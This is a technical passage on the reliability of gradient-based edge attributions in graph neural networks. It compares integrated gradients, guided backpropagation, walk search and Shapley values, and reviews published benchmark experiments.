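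The gradient can have the same sign as the deletion effect even when the slope changes sign between weights 0 and 1. In the two-node model with $x_v=-1$ and any feature $x_u$, the slope is $2x_u-2\omega$ and the deletion effect is $2x_u-1$. The slope changes sign whenever $x_u$ lies between 0 and 1, but the gradient (the slope at $\omega=1$) and the deletion effect have opposite signs only if $x_u$ lies between 0.5 and 1. If $x_u$ is 0.25, for example, the gradient is −1.5 and the deletion effect is −0.5. So the graph classification result means that the gradient's sign isn't guaranteed to be right there, but it doesn't mean that most signs are wrong. A direct test would count the edges whose gradient and deletion effect have the same sign.

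The node classification result is more reassuring, since an edge whose slope keeps its sign must have a deletion effect of that sign. The result could be weaker than it appears, though, because He and colleagues don't specify whether the other edges stay at weight 1 while one varies, as the rule requires. They also don't specify whether the percentages include edges outside the target's computation graph, whose gradients are always 0 and can't change sign.

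They don't explain why the two tasks differ so much. One possible reason is that their graph classifiers average the final vectors of all nodes, so an edge can affect the prediction through walks to every node rather than to a single target. These effects can offset each other. Another possible reason is that these models use layer normalisation, which rescales each vector using its own mean and spread, making the output nonlinear in the edge weights. Training the same models without layer normalisation would show how much it contributes to the difference.

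For node classification, the sign of an edge gradient is a reasonable first guess at the direction of the deletion effect. For graph classification, it's safer to treat the sign as describing only small changes in the weight, and to delete the edge before calling it positive or negative evidence. This check often takes little compute. Deleting every edge in turn takes one forward pass per edge, and Chen and colleagues list an average of about 20 edges per molecule in MUTAG and about 73 per graph in PROTEINS. Gradients save the most computation on large graphs such as citation networks, where the task is usually node classification and the signs appear to be more stable.

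## Do integrated gradients and other variants give a better answer?

An edge gradient describes how the model behaves near the actual graph, so it misses an edge whose effect has already saturated. Integrated gradients also take weaker versions of the graph into account. They start from a baseline, usually the graph with all edge weights at 0, and raise all the weights together until they reach their actual values. An edge's score is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the change in its weight:

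$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=(\omega_e-\omega'_e)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial \omega_e}\big(\omega'+\alpha(\omega-\omega')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\omega'$ is the baseline weights, $\omega$ is the actual weights, and $\alpha$ is the position on the path between them. For an unweighted graph and an empty baseline, the factor in front is 1. *Explainable Multilayer Graph Neural Network for cancer gene prediction* uses this version, with node features held fixed, to find which protein interaction networks matter for each gene.

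In practice, a sum over evenly spaced steps replaces the integral. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

### Completeness

The scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual graph:

$$\sum_e \mathrm{IG}(e)=\Phi(\omega)-\Phi(\omega').$$

This property is called completeness. It follows from the chain rule, because the output's rate of change along the path is the sum of the edges' gradients, each multiplied by the change in that edge's weight. Completeness also provides a check on the computation, because if the scores don't add up to the change in output, the numerical sum that approximates the integral needs more steps.

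In the redundant-edge model $\min(1,\omega_a+\omega_b)$, both weights equal $\alpha$ along the path, so the output is $\min(1,2\alpha)$. Each edge has a gradient of 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, and 0 afterward. Integrated gradients therefore gives each edge a score of 0.5, whereas the plain gradient and the single deletion both gave 0.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) holds that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) similarly reads each score as a contribution to part of the change in output. That is a weak kind of meaning for a single edge, since three quite different models give the same scores:

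| Output | Gradient of each edge | Deletion effect of each edge | Integrated gradient of each edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\omega_a+\omega_b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\min(1,\omega_a+\omega_b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\omega_a\,\omega_b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Completeness makes the scores sum to 1 in all three cases, but we can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether removing the edge would lower the output by 0, 0.5 or 1.

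The scores also depend on the path. If we raise $\omega_a$ to 1 first and then $\omega_b$, the redundant model gives edge $a$ a score of 1 and edge $b$ a score of 0. The opposite order swaps the scores, and both results satisfy completeness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that such results strengthen the case for the straight line, but points out that they fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

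As in the previous section, a path that changes only one edge gives that edge's deletion effect, which takes less computation to find directly. A path that changes a group of edges is more useful. The explainer in the software package GSNN can integrate over selected edges while keeping all the others at full strength. The scores then add up to the effect of deleting the whole group, so completeness holds relative to the graph without the selected edges. The documentation's warning that completeness fails in this case is correct relative to the empty graph.

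### Models in which the signs stay the same

Integrated gradients sometimes only rescale the plain gradients. Take an $L$-layer model with sum aggregation, ReLUs and no biases, and scale all edge weights by $\alpha$, including those of the self-loops. The first layer's vectors shrink by a factor of $\alpha$, the second layer's by $\alpha^2$, and the logit by $\alpha^L$. No ReLU switches on or off, and every edge gradient shrinks by $\alpha^{L-1}$. The average of $\alpha^{L-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/L$, so

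$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=\frac{1}{L}\,\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\omega_e}.$$

The ranking and the signs are then the same as the plain gradient's, including its mistakes. In the two-node model from the previous section, the undirected edge had a gradient of −0.5 and a deletion effect of +0.5. Its integrated gradient is −0.25, so the sign is still wrong. The earlier inactive ReLU, with messages 2 and −3, stays inactive along the whole path, so both edges still score 0.

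This pattern can fail when the model has biases, which is why integrated gradients help in the redundant model, whose hidden unit has a bias of 1. It can also fail when the self-loops stay at weight 1. In the two-node model, only the undirected edge then changes along the path, so its score is +0.5, the same as its deletion effect. The sign of the score therefore depends on whether the software scales the self-loops.

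Models that average by dividing by the sum of the edge weights have a different problem. Scaling all the weights by $\alpha$ leaves the average unchanged until they reach 0, where it is undefined. The gradients grow as $1/\alpha$, so the integral diverges for any edge with a non-zero gradient. A program that approximates the integral in steps still returns a score, but the score keeps growing as steps are added. In a one-layer model, it is 4.5 times the plain gradient with 50 steps and 6.3 times with 300. A self-loop with a fixed weight prevents this by keeping the divisor above 0.

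### Choosing a baseline

Removing all of a graph's edges leaves its node features in place. A paper in Cora without any citation links still has its words, and a model that keeps its self-loops can use them to classify the paper. If the model gave the right class a probability of 0.50 without links and 0.57 with them, the attributions of all the edges would add up to 0.07. That total is a reasonable measure of what the links added, but it doesn't explain the whole prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no signal and gives an output near zero, and an empty graph doesn't guarantee either.

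The path also runs through graphs with fractional edges, such as one in which every citation or bond has a weight of 0.3. If the model was trained only on whole edges, its gradients on these graphs may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

Absent edges need a baseline other than the empty graph, because their weight is 0 in both that graph and the actual one, so they would always score 0. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for the edges that an attacker should add or remove to change a prediction. They used the all-zero matrix as the baseline for existing edges and the all-one matrix, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, for absent ones. They also multiplied the average gradient for an absent edge by +1 instead of the standard definition's −1, so that a positive score means that adding the edge raises the output.

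The all-one baseline is far from any real graph. Only about 0.15% of the possible links in Cora exist, so almost every graph on the path is unlike those the model trained on. Scores from the two baselines also add up to different totals, so a joint ranking of existing and absent edges is hard to interpret.

*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) criticises earlier attacks for using the gradient at the current graph and ignoring how it varies as an edge's weight goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients only partly address this criticism, because the integration path changes all the edges at once, while an attacker flips a few and leaves the rest unchanged.

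The StellarGraph library implements the method of Wu and colleagues. Its tutorial scores existing links from an all-zero baseline, then deletes each link around one paper in turn to get a second set of scores. It calls the two sets "relatively consistent", based on comparing drawings by eye for a single prediction. The tutorial also lists the "top 10 most important links", but the code sorts the scores from highest to lowest and takes the last ten, which are the lowest. A reader would therefore mistake the strongest evidence against the prediction for the strongest evidence in favour of it.

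### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass instead of averaging over several graphs. At each ReLU, it keeps the sensitivity only if the unit is active, as usual, and the sensitivity is positive:

$$g_{\text{below}}=\mathbf 1[a>0]\;\mathbf 1[g_{\text{above}}>0]\;g_{\text{above}},$$

where $a$ is the unit's input and $g_{\text{above}}$ is the sensitivity arriving from the layer above.

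Clipping doesn't make every edge score positive, because the score is still the product of the sensitivity and the message. For an edge into a node with a single active unit, the possible results are:

| Message | Sensitivity | Edge gradient | Guided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| −2 | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 6 | 0 |

With one unit, any non-zero guided score has the sign of the message. With several units, clipping can reverse the sign of the gradient. If an edge carries the message $(1,1)$ and the sensitivities are 2 and −3, its gradient is −1, but its guided score is 2 because clipping replaces the −3 with 0. The edge then looks like positive evidence even though it lowers the output. Clipping doesn't affect edges into the last layer if no ReLU follows, so a one-layer model of this kind gives the same scores with and without it.

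Guided backpropagation doesn't fix saturation either. Sundararajan and colleagues note that it passes nothing through an inactive ReLU, so both edges in the redundant model still score 0. It can still be good at finding the relevant part of a graph. On synthetic node classification tasks, *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* ranks gradient-based methods such as guided backpropagation second, after a search over subgraphs. But finding the relevant part doesn't establish the sign of its effect, and plain gradients are the safer choice for telling positive from negative evidence.

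### Scoring walks instead of edges

All the scores so far give each edge one number, which can hide how edges work together. Suppose nodes $a$ and $b$ both send messages to $m$, which sends one to the target $v$. If the walk $a\to m\to v$ contributes 3 to the output and $b\to m\to v$ contributes −3, the edge $m\to v$ has a gradient of 0 in the second layer. This correctly predicts that deleting the edge there won't change the output, but it doesn't show that two large, opposite contributions pass through the edge.

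Walk scores keep them apart. In a linear model, a walk's score is its term in the output. For nonlinear models, Schnake and colleagues developed GNN-LRP, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the output among walks. The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers, so *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) proposes ways to find the highest-scoring walks without scoring them all. One method, AMP-ave, works backwards from the output and keeps the best next step for each node. To choose that step, it averages over the units inside a node, treating them as interchangeable.

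He and colleagues search in the same order but keep the full vectors. They compared their method with AMP-ave on their Infection task, using only nodes with a single shortest path from an infected node. Their method recovered 99.07% of the true paths and AMP-ave recovered 91.12%, and each method took about 8 seconds. Both used a scoring rule equivalent to the gradient times the input. Xiong and colleagues had already reported that AMP-ave is inaccurate with this rule and recommended one that gives more weight to positive contributions, so the comparison tested AMP-ave in an unfavourable setting.

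The search by He and colleagues can miss the best walk, although they call it exact. It keeps only one route from each node to the target, chosen using the sum of the vectors that arrive there. Suppose three walks bring the vectors $(5,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(0,4)$ to a node, which sum to $(5,8)$. One route onwards uses only the first entry and another uses only the second. The search keeps the second route, because 8 is more than 5, and returns a walk worth 4. The best walk takes the first route and is worth 5. The 99.07% is still a strong experimental result, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

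He and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients on this task. The evidence that integrated gradients do worse than walk search comes from Xiong and colleagues, who used a different task called Infection. In it, 2% of 1,000 people carry a disease and infect each of their contacts with probability 0.6 at each of four time steps, and a GCN predicts who will be infected at the end. The true chain of infection was among the top five walks found by AMP-ave, a walk search method, 94.22% of the time. Xiong and colleagues also took the 25 edges with the highest integrated gradients, built all possible walks from them, and scored each walk by the sum or the product of its edge scores. Both scoring methods did clearly worse than AMP-ave.

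This shows that edge scores work poorly for reconstructing a chain. The reconstruction could fail even if the scores are right for individual edges, because a chain is lost if even one of its edges falls outside the top 25, and adding up positive scores favours longer walks. Xiong and colleagues also tested the methods on finding individual edges, in graphs that contain either a house or a circle. AMP-ave found all the edges of these shapes sooner than integrated gradients or plain gradients did.

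Walk search can be fast. On the Infection graphs, finding the best walk took 0.14 seconds and finding the best 25 took 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for integrated gradients. Xiong and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive search would take more than $10^{11}$ seconds, but that figure seems to include sequences of nodes that aren't connected by edges. Each node has about four incoming edges plus a self-loop, so only around $5^4=625$ four-step walks end at a typical target.

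### Shapley values for edges

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For edges, imagine adding them to an empty graph one at a time and recording how much each one changes the output when it arrives. An edge's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_e=\sum_{S\subseteq E\setminus\{e\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|E|-|S|-1)!}{|E|!}\,\big(\Phi(S\cup\{e\})-\Phi(S)\big).$$

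$\Phi(S)$ is the output when only the edges in $S$ are present. The deletion effect is the single term in which all the other edges are present. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the output minus the output without edges. Each edge's Shapley value is 0.5 in all three models in the completeness table.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ when a walk repeats an edge. A walk that crosses edge $a$ twice and edge $b$ once contributes $\omega_a^2\omega_b$. Integrated gradients give 2/3 to $a$ and 1/3 to $b$, because the output depends more steeply on $\omega_a$. Shapley values give 1/2 to each, because the walk disappears if either edge is missing.

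Shapley values have a bigger advantage at the inactive ReLU with the messages 2 and −3. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path and give both edges 0. Shapley values recover the signs, giving 1 and −1, because their average includes the graph with only the first edge, in which the unit is active.

They use only whole edges, so they avoid fractional bonds. But most of the subgraphs they average over lack many edges, and a molecule missing half its bonds may be as unlike the training data as one with every bond at half strength. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that such unusual combinations could distort the scores.

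There are too many subgraphs to run them all, so software has to sample them. *EdgeSHAPer* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and colleagues, 2022) does this for molecules and colours bonds red or blue according to the sign of their contribution. *Protocol to explain graph neural network predictions* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath, 2022) found 100 sampling steps sufficient and gives a running time of 1 to 1.5 minutes per molecule on a laptop. Each sample takes two forward passes, so a molecule with 20 bonds, stored as 40 directed edges, needs 8,000 passes at 100 samples per edge. Integrated gradients with 50 steps need 50 forward and 50 backward passes, and deleting each bond once needs 20 forward passes plus the original prediction.

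The protocol lets users check whether the scores sum to the predicted probability. Exact Shapley values sum to it only if the model gives a probability of 0 to the molecule without its bonds, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that too few samples were drawn.

Sampling also makes the scores vary slightly from run to run, but the choice of calculation method may cause larger differences. Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models*, found that explanations from different variants of the Shapley calculation agreed little, even for highly accurate predictions. They compared feature scores rather than edge scores, but EdgeSHAPer involves similar choices. For example, it samples random graphs in which edges exist with a probability the user can set, which defaults to the density of the molecule's own graph. Repeating the calculation with another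 probability would show whether a bond's sign depends on this setting.

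## Does changing the graph according to the signs move the output as predicted?

If the sign of an edge's gradient shows whether the edge raises or lowers an output, then keeping only the edges with positive gradients should raise the output, and keeping only those with negative gradients should lower it. Daza and colleagues tested this prediction with the similarity between two nodes as the output. They interpreted a gradient's size and sign in the common way, as the strength and direction of the edge's influence.

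### Explaining why two nodes are similar

The GNN in this study has no labels to predict. The similarity of nodes $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their final vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$, called embeddings:

$$y(i,j)=\frac{z_i^{T}z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}.$$

A search system can rank nodes by this cosine score to find those most like a given one. Daza and colleagues argue that all the edges around the two nodes matter to the score. Any small change to these edges can shift it, whereas a class label can stay the same even when a node loses much of its neighbourhood. They therefore argue for signed scores for edges, because an explanation that only sorts edges into relevant and irrelevant is of little use here.

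Without labels, the model needs another training objective. The study uses four methods:

- Graph Autoencoders (GAE) train the embeddings to reconstruct the adjacency matrix.
- Variational Graph Autoencoders (VGAE) do the same, but represent each node by a probability distribution.
- Deep Graph Infomax (DGI) maximises the mutual information between the node embeddings and a summary of the whole graph.
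- Graph Contrastive Representation Learning (GRACE) perturbs the edges and features to get different views of each node, and trains the model by comparing them.

The main experiments use a two-layer GCN trained on seven graphs. In the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, linked papers tend to be similar. Neighbours are often dissimilar in Chameleon and Squirrel, which are networks of hyperlinked Wikipedia pages, and in Actor, which links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. The seventh graph, DBpedia50k, has 30,449 entities from the knowledge graph DBpedia.

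### Fidelity and effect overlap

For each pair of nodes, Daza and colleagues split the edges into two groups. They split gradients at 0 and GNNExplainer's mask values at 0.5. They then ran the model on a graph built from the upper group, which gave the similarity $y_a$, and on one built from the lower group, which gave $y_b$. The fidelity scores are the changes from the original similarity:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_a=y_a-y,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_b=y_b-y.$$

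A positive score means that the similarity rose, not that the explanation is good. Daza and colleagues call an explanation actionable if these changes are predictable. For gradients, $\mathrm{Fid}_a$ should be positive and $\mathrm{Fid}_b$ negative. Daza and colleagues averaged each score over 1,000 random pairs of nodes.

They call an explanation consistent if keeping the upper group has a different effect from keeping the lower one. To measure this, they count the pairs whose similarity rises ($a_1$) or falls ($a_2$) with the upper group, and the pairs whose similarity rises ($b_1$) or falls ($b_2$) with the lower group. The effect overlap is

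$$\mathrm{EO}=\frac{\min(a_1,b_1)+\min(a_2,b_2)}{\max(a_1,b_1)+\max(a_2,b_2)}.$$

Suppose the upper group raises the similarity of nine out of ten pairs and lowers that of one, while the lower group raises it for two and lowers it for eight. The overlap is $(2+1)/(9+8)$, or 0.18. It would be 0 if the two groups always had opposite effects, and 1 if their counts were the same.

The overlap, $\mathrm{EO}$, is easier to interpret as the difference between the two groups in the share of pairs whose similarity rises. If every pair's similarity changes, this difference is $(1-\mathrm{EO})/(1+\mathrm{EO})$. In the example it is 0.7, because the shares are 90% and 20%.

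Because the overlap compares totals, it can miss opposite effects on individual pairs. If the upper group raises five pairs and lowers the other five, and the lower group does the reverse for every pair, the overlap is 1. An explainer that got every sign backwards would also have an overlap of 0, so the overlap has to be read together with the fidelity scores.

### Results for the GCN

These are the results for Cora with GAE embeddings:

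| Method | Fidelity, upper group | Fidelity, lower group | Effect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | +0.118 | −0.076 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.279 | −0.067 | 0.013 |
| GNNExplainer | +0.133 | +0.019 | 0.451 |

The plain gradient's overlap of 0.033 means, by the conversion above, that the shares of rising pairs differed by about 94 percentage points. The positive group must therefore have raised the similarity of at least 94% of pairs, and the negative group at most 6%. The difference for GNNExplainer was 38 points. The overlap shows only how far apart the two groups are, so overlaps of this size don't support Daza and colleagues' reading that GNNExplainer's upper group raises the score in about half of the cases and lowers it in the other half.

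On the six graphs other than DBpedia50k, both of GNNExplainer's groups raised the average similarity in 22 of the 24 combinations of graph and training method. GNNExplainer's values don't represent directions, so there was no reason to expect its lower group to reduce the score. But the result may also mean that removing edges tends to make nodes more similar, whichever edges remain. The study doesn't include a random split of the edges, which would show how much of the +0.118 comes from that.

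Daza and colleagues write that keeping the edges above the threshold "always" raises the similarity and keeping those below it always lowers it. With the GCN, the plain gradient's averages match this claim in 27 of 28 combinations, including those with DBpedia50k. The exception is DGI on Actor, where the scores are −0.009 and −0.012, with an overlap of 0.511. Integrated gradients also fail there, with scores of −0.087 and −0.373.

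### Where the prediction fails

The exceptions multiply with other architectures. Daza and colleagues repeated the experiments with SGC, a simplified GCN that replaces the layers with one multiplication by a power of the adjacency matrix, GraphSAGE, which concatenates a node's earlier embeddings with what it receives from its neighbours, and MixHop, which uses several powers of the adjacency matrix in each layer. On DBpedia50k they also used R-GCN, which has separate parameters for each type of relation. This makes 116 combinations of graph, architecture and training method. A count of the average fidelity scores for the plain gradient gives:

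| Training method | As predicted | Both groups lower the similarity | Both groups raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| VGAE | 26 | 0 | 3 |
| DGI | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| GRACE | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction holds in 95 of the 116 combinations, and DGI accounts for 17 of the 21 failures. The four cases in which both groups raise the similarity are on Pubmed and Squirrel, with MixHop or SGC.

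The failures are large for GraphSAGE models trained with DGI. On Cora, keeping the positive edges lowered the similarity by 0.303, and keeping the negative ones lowered it by 0.410. The overlap was 0.946, so the shares of rising pairs differed by only about 3 points. Daza and colleagues suggest that the similarity function is "globally fragile" in this setting, meaning that almost any intervention reduces the similarity and no explainer could separate the edges by sign. This is possible, but it mostly restates the result. Removing random edges would test it, because the similarity should fall by a similar amount if the function is fragile.

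They offer a different explanation for the high overlaps when DGI uses the GCN on Chameleon, Actor and Squirrel. DGI is known to do worse on graphs where neighbouring nodes are dissimilar, so its embeddings there may be poor and sensitive to interventions. That can't explain all the failures, since DGI with GraphSAGE or MixHop also fails on all three citation networks, where neighbours tend to be similar. With SGC, DGI works on Chameleon and Actor but fails on Citeseer and Pubmed.

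Daza and colleagues still prefer gradients for DGI with GraphSAGE, saying that gradients produce stronger interventions than GNNExplainer. But they defined an actionable explanation as one with a predictable effect, and gradients don't meet that definition when their sign predicts a rise and the output falls sharply.

A weaker prediction, that the positive group leaves a higher average similarity than the negative group, holds much more often. It is correct in 113 of 116 combinations for the plain gradient and in all 116 for integrated gradients. The plain gradient's three failures are again with DGI: GraphSAGE on Citeseer and Pubmed, and SGC on Pubmed. The signs are therefore more reliable for ranking the two groups than for predicting whether the similarity will rise or fall from its original value.

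### What the intervention does to the graph

Daza and colleagues describe their intervention as keeping some edges and discarding others, but their equations also reweight the edges that are kept. They form a matrix $M_a$ that contains the gradient values at or above 0, with zeros elsewhere, and a matrix $M_b$ that contains the values below 0. They then multiply the adjacency matrix by each of these matrices, entry by entry. An edge with a gradient of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2 rather than 1, and an edge with a gradient of −0.1 gets a weight of −0.1, which reverses the sign of its message rather than removing it.

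The difference matters even in a linear model. Let the output be $0.2\,\omega_1+0.2\,\omega_2-0.1\,\omega_3$, so that the gradients are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1.

| Intervention | Edge weights | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | |
| Keep the positive edges at full weight | 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Keep the negative edge at full weight | 0, 0, 1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Multiply by the positive gradients | 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
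| Multiply by the negative gradient | 0, 0, −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.29 |

Actually deleting edges moves the output in the directions that the signs predict. Multiplying the edge weights by their gradients lowers the output both times, because the edges with positive gradients lose most of their weight and the edge with a negative gradient, whose weight changes sign, makes a small positive contribution. The same pattern appears with DGI and GraphSAGE, although the function in this example is not fragile. But multiplying by the gradients can't fully explain those failures, since GraphSAGE models trained with GAE, VGAE or GRACE behave as predicted.

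Negative weights also interfere with a GCN's degree normalisation. If the weights of a node's edges add up to −0.5, the self-loop brings its degree to 0.5, and the normalisation doubles the message that the node sends to itself instead of shrinking it. If they add up to less than −1, the degree is negative, and the GCN layer in PyTorch Geometric raises it to the power −0.5, which has no real value. When DGL, another GNN library, normalises weights by both nodes' degrees, it raises an error if any weight isn't positive.

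The code may differ from the equations, judging by the results. If most gradients are small, multiplying the edges by them leaves two nearly empty graphs, and the model should give similar scores on both. But the average scores on Cora with GAE differ by 0.194, so either many gradients were large or the program kept the selected edges at full weight. Daza and colleagues have published their implementation as exigraph, and the line that builds the mask would show whether the program kept full weights.

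What the study supports depends on how its code masks edges. If the code uses masks of 0 and 1, the experiment deletes all the edges of one sign together. The results are then good evidence that the signs usually predict the direction of a joint deletion, which is more than the theory guarantees, since edges can interact. They would still be weak evidence about single edges, because a few edges with large effects can determine the effect of deleting the whole group. If the code follows the equations, the experiment shows that reweighting a graph by its positive gradients usually gives a higher similarity than reweighting it by its negative ones, which would be useful but isn't evidence about removing edges.

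Under either reading, the main experiment doesn't test whether the size of an edge's gradient measures the strength of its influence. A test would need to compare each edge's gradient with the change in output after deleting that edge, or the summed gradients of a group of edges with the change after deleting the group.

### Dropping most of the edges

The sparsity experiment comes closer to testing the size of the edge scores. Daza and colleagues dropped up to 90% of the edges in each group, starting with those whose scores were closest to zero. The fidelity scores and the effect overlap stayed almost constant on all the graphs. The experiment covered only integrated gradients and GAE embeddings.

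If the selected edges have full weight, the result suggests that the edges with the largest scores account for most of the effect, although a comparison with a randomly chosen tenth of each group would strengthen the evidence. If the scores are used as weights, the result is nearly guaranteed, because the dropped edges already had the smallest weights.

Which edges count towards the 90% also matters. The upper group includes edges with a score of exactly 0, and most of a large graph lies outside the computation graphs of any two nodes. For two papers like the one in StellarGraph's tutorial, those computation graphs would contain only about 3% of Cora's edges and self-loops. If edges scored 0 count, dropping 90% of the upper group might not remove any edge that affects the score.

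### Lilies and orchids

Daza and colleagues also compare two explanations by eye. In DBpedia50k, the GAE embeddings of *Lilium* and *Dendrobium*, two genera of flowering plants, have a cosine similarity of 0.705. Integrated gradients give the largest positive scores to the edges that link the genera to "Plant" and "Flowering Plant". GNNExplainer highlights only a few edges, none of them next to either genus.

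The first explanation is closer to what a botanist would say, and it also makes sense for a GNN, since two nodes that receive messages from the same neighbours tend to get similar embeddings. However, matching a botanist's explanation doesn't show what the model relies on. Deleting the links to "Plant" and "Flowering Plant" and recomputing the 0.705 would give evidence of that.

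## How do edge gradients compare with other explanation methods in tests?

Researchers test explanation methods in two main ways. They either compare an explanation with a ground-truth explanation, such as a house attached to a random graph, or change the graph according to the explanation and measure how far the output moves. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, call agreement with the ground truth plausibility, and they split fidelity into two parts. If $G$ is the graph, $S$ is the explanation and $p$ is the predicted probability of the class, these are

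$$\text{sufficiency}=p(G)-p(S),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=p(G)-p(G\setminus S).$$

A good explanation has a sufficiency score near 0, because the explanation alone gives about the same prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it changes the prediction greatly. If a model doesn't use the house, a correct explanation leaves the house out, so it fails the plausibility test even though it may score well on fidelity.

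### Deleting edges in ranked order

In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues published a large comparison of eight explainers that uses no ground truth. It covers ten tasks, one about nodes and one about edges for each of five datasets. With 100 targets per task and two models (a GCN and a GAT), this gives 2,000 predictions, or 16,000 combinations of prediction and explainer. They generated about two million explanations, so most must be repeated runs, which they use to check whether an explainer produces the same explanation each time.

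To compute the pertinence score, the test deletes edges in the explainer's order, from the highest score to the lowest, until the prediction changes or 100 edges are gone. The pertinence score is the fraction of deletions after which the output is lower than after the same number of deletions in a random order, averaged over at least 30 random orders. Suppose the prediction changes after three deletions, with outputs of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 in the explainer's order and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in a random order. The score for that random order is 2/3, because the tie at the second step counts as a failure.

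These are the edge results:

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Input×Gradient, which equals the signed edge gradient when edges are unweighted, does almost as well as integrated gradients but takes 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with up to 1.3 seconds. Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default.

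The regression results are further evidence that Saliency discards the gradient's sign in these tests. Captum's guided backpropagation changes only ordinary ReLUs, but the regression models use leaky ReLUs, which let a small part of negative values through. Guided backpropagation should therefore give plain signed gradients in these models. Its results match those of Input×Gradient, while Saliency's are much lower.

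GNNExplainer's low scores are harder to interpret. Nerini and colleagues attribute them to its lack of access to the model's internals and its reliance on random perturbations. But GNNExplainer runs gradient descent through the model, so it uses the internals. Too few optimisation steps may partly explain the scores. In node classification, it took 0.87 seconds per explanation, which is enough time for roughly 90 passes at the speed of the gradient methods.

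Pertinence also counts only how often one order is ahead, not by how much. The methods differ less in the number of deletions needed to change a prediction. In node classification, this number averaged 37.0 for integrated gradients, 38.4 for Input×Gradient, 42.1 for Saliency and 42.8 for GNNExplainer. If a prediction never changes, the count is 100 or the number of available edges, whichever is smaller, which brings the averages closer together.

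### Earlier comparisons

Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight architectures and six synthetic datasets. They discarded models with training accuracy below 95% and explained only correctly classified training examples. To compare edge scores with node scores, they gave each node the average score of its edges. They measured plausibility as the chance that a node in the planted pattern scored higher than a node outside it, counting ties as half.

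Across the four graph classification datasets, the edge gradient on a GraphConv model ranked first for plausibility, and integrated gradients over edges on the same architecture ranked first for fidelity. GraphConv sums the messages from each node's neighbours, each multiplied by an edge weight, without dividing by node degree. Gradients should suit such a model, although the study didn't test whether this design caused the rankings.

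The order changed with other architectures and tasks. SubgraphX, which searches for an important subgraph, did best on average across architectures in graph classification. In node classification, Grad-CAM on GraphSAGE scored best for plausibility, and GNNExplainer on GIN scored best for fidelity. GIN was the hardest architecture to explain in graph classification but the easiest, by fidelity, in node classification. The rankings use only the class that each method explained best, so a method could rank highly while failing on the other classes.

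*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) found Saliency to be the best method on ten real node classification datasets but among the least accurate at finding planted patterns. Saliency here differentiates with respect to node features rather than edges and averages the results for an edge's two endpoints, so its success is only indirect evidence for edge gradients.

Personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk from the target visits them, performed best on the planted patterns even though it does not use the model. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks just by selecting parts of the graph close to the target, without revealing anything about how the model makes its predictions.

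*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) compared nine explainers, and two of its fidelity tests ranked the gradient and GNNExplainer in opposite orders. One test keeps the features that the explanation marks as important, replaces the rest with random values from the dataset, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. For a GCN on Cora, GNNExplainer scored 0.71 and the gradient scored 0.15, the same as an empty explanation. The other test used film reviews represented as graphs and measured sufficiency, where lower is better, and comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The gradient scored 0.02 and 0.39, while GNNExplainer did much worse, with 0.56 and −0.01.

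The scale of the scores may explain part of this reversal. The Cora test multiplies each feature by its score, so very small gradients replace nearly everything with noise even if they rank the features perfectly. The film review test selects the top 1% to 50% of nodes, so only the ranking matters. The Cora test also scored features while the film review test scored nodes, and neither scored edges directly.

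### When the model doesn't use the planted pattern

A ground-truth explanation describes how the designer of a task would solve it, but a trained model may solve it differently. Faber and colleagues warned about this when they introduced the Negative Evidence task. The datasets of Longa and colleagues contain several examples.

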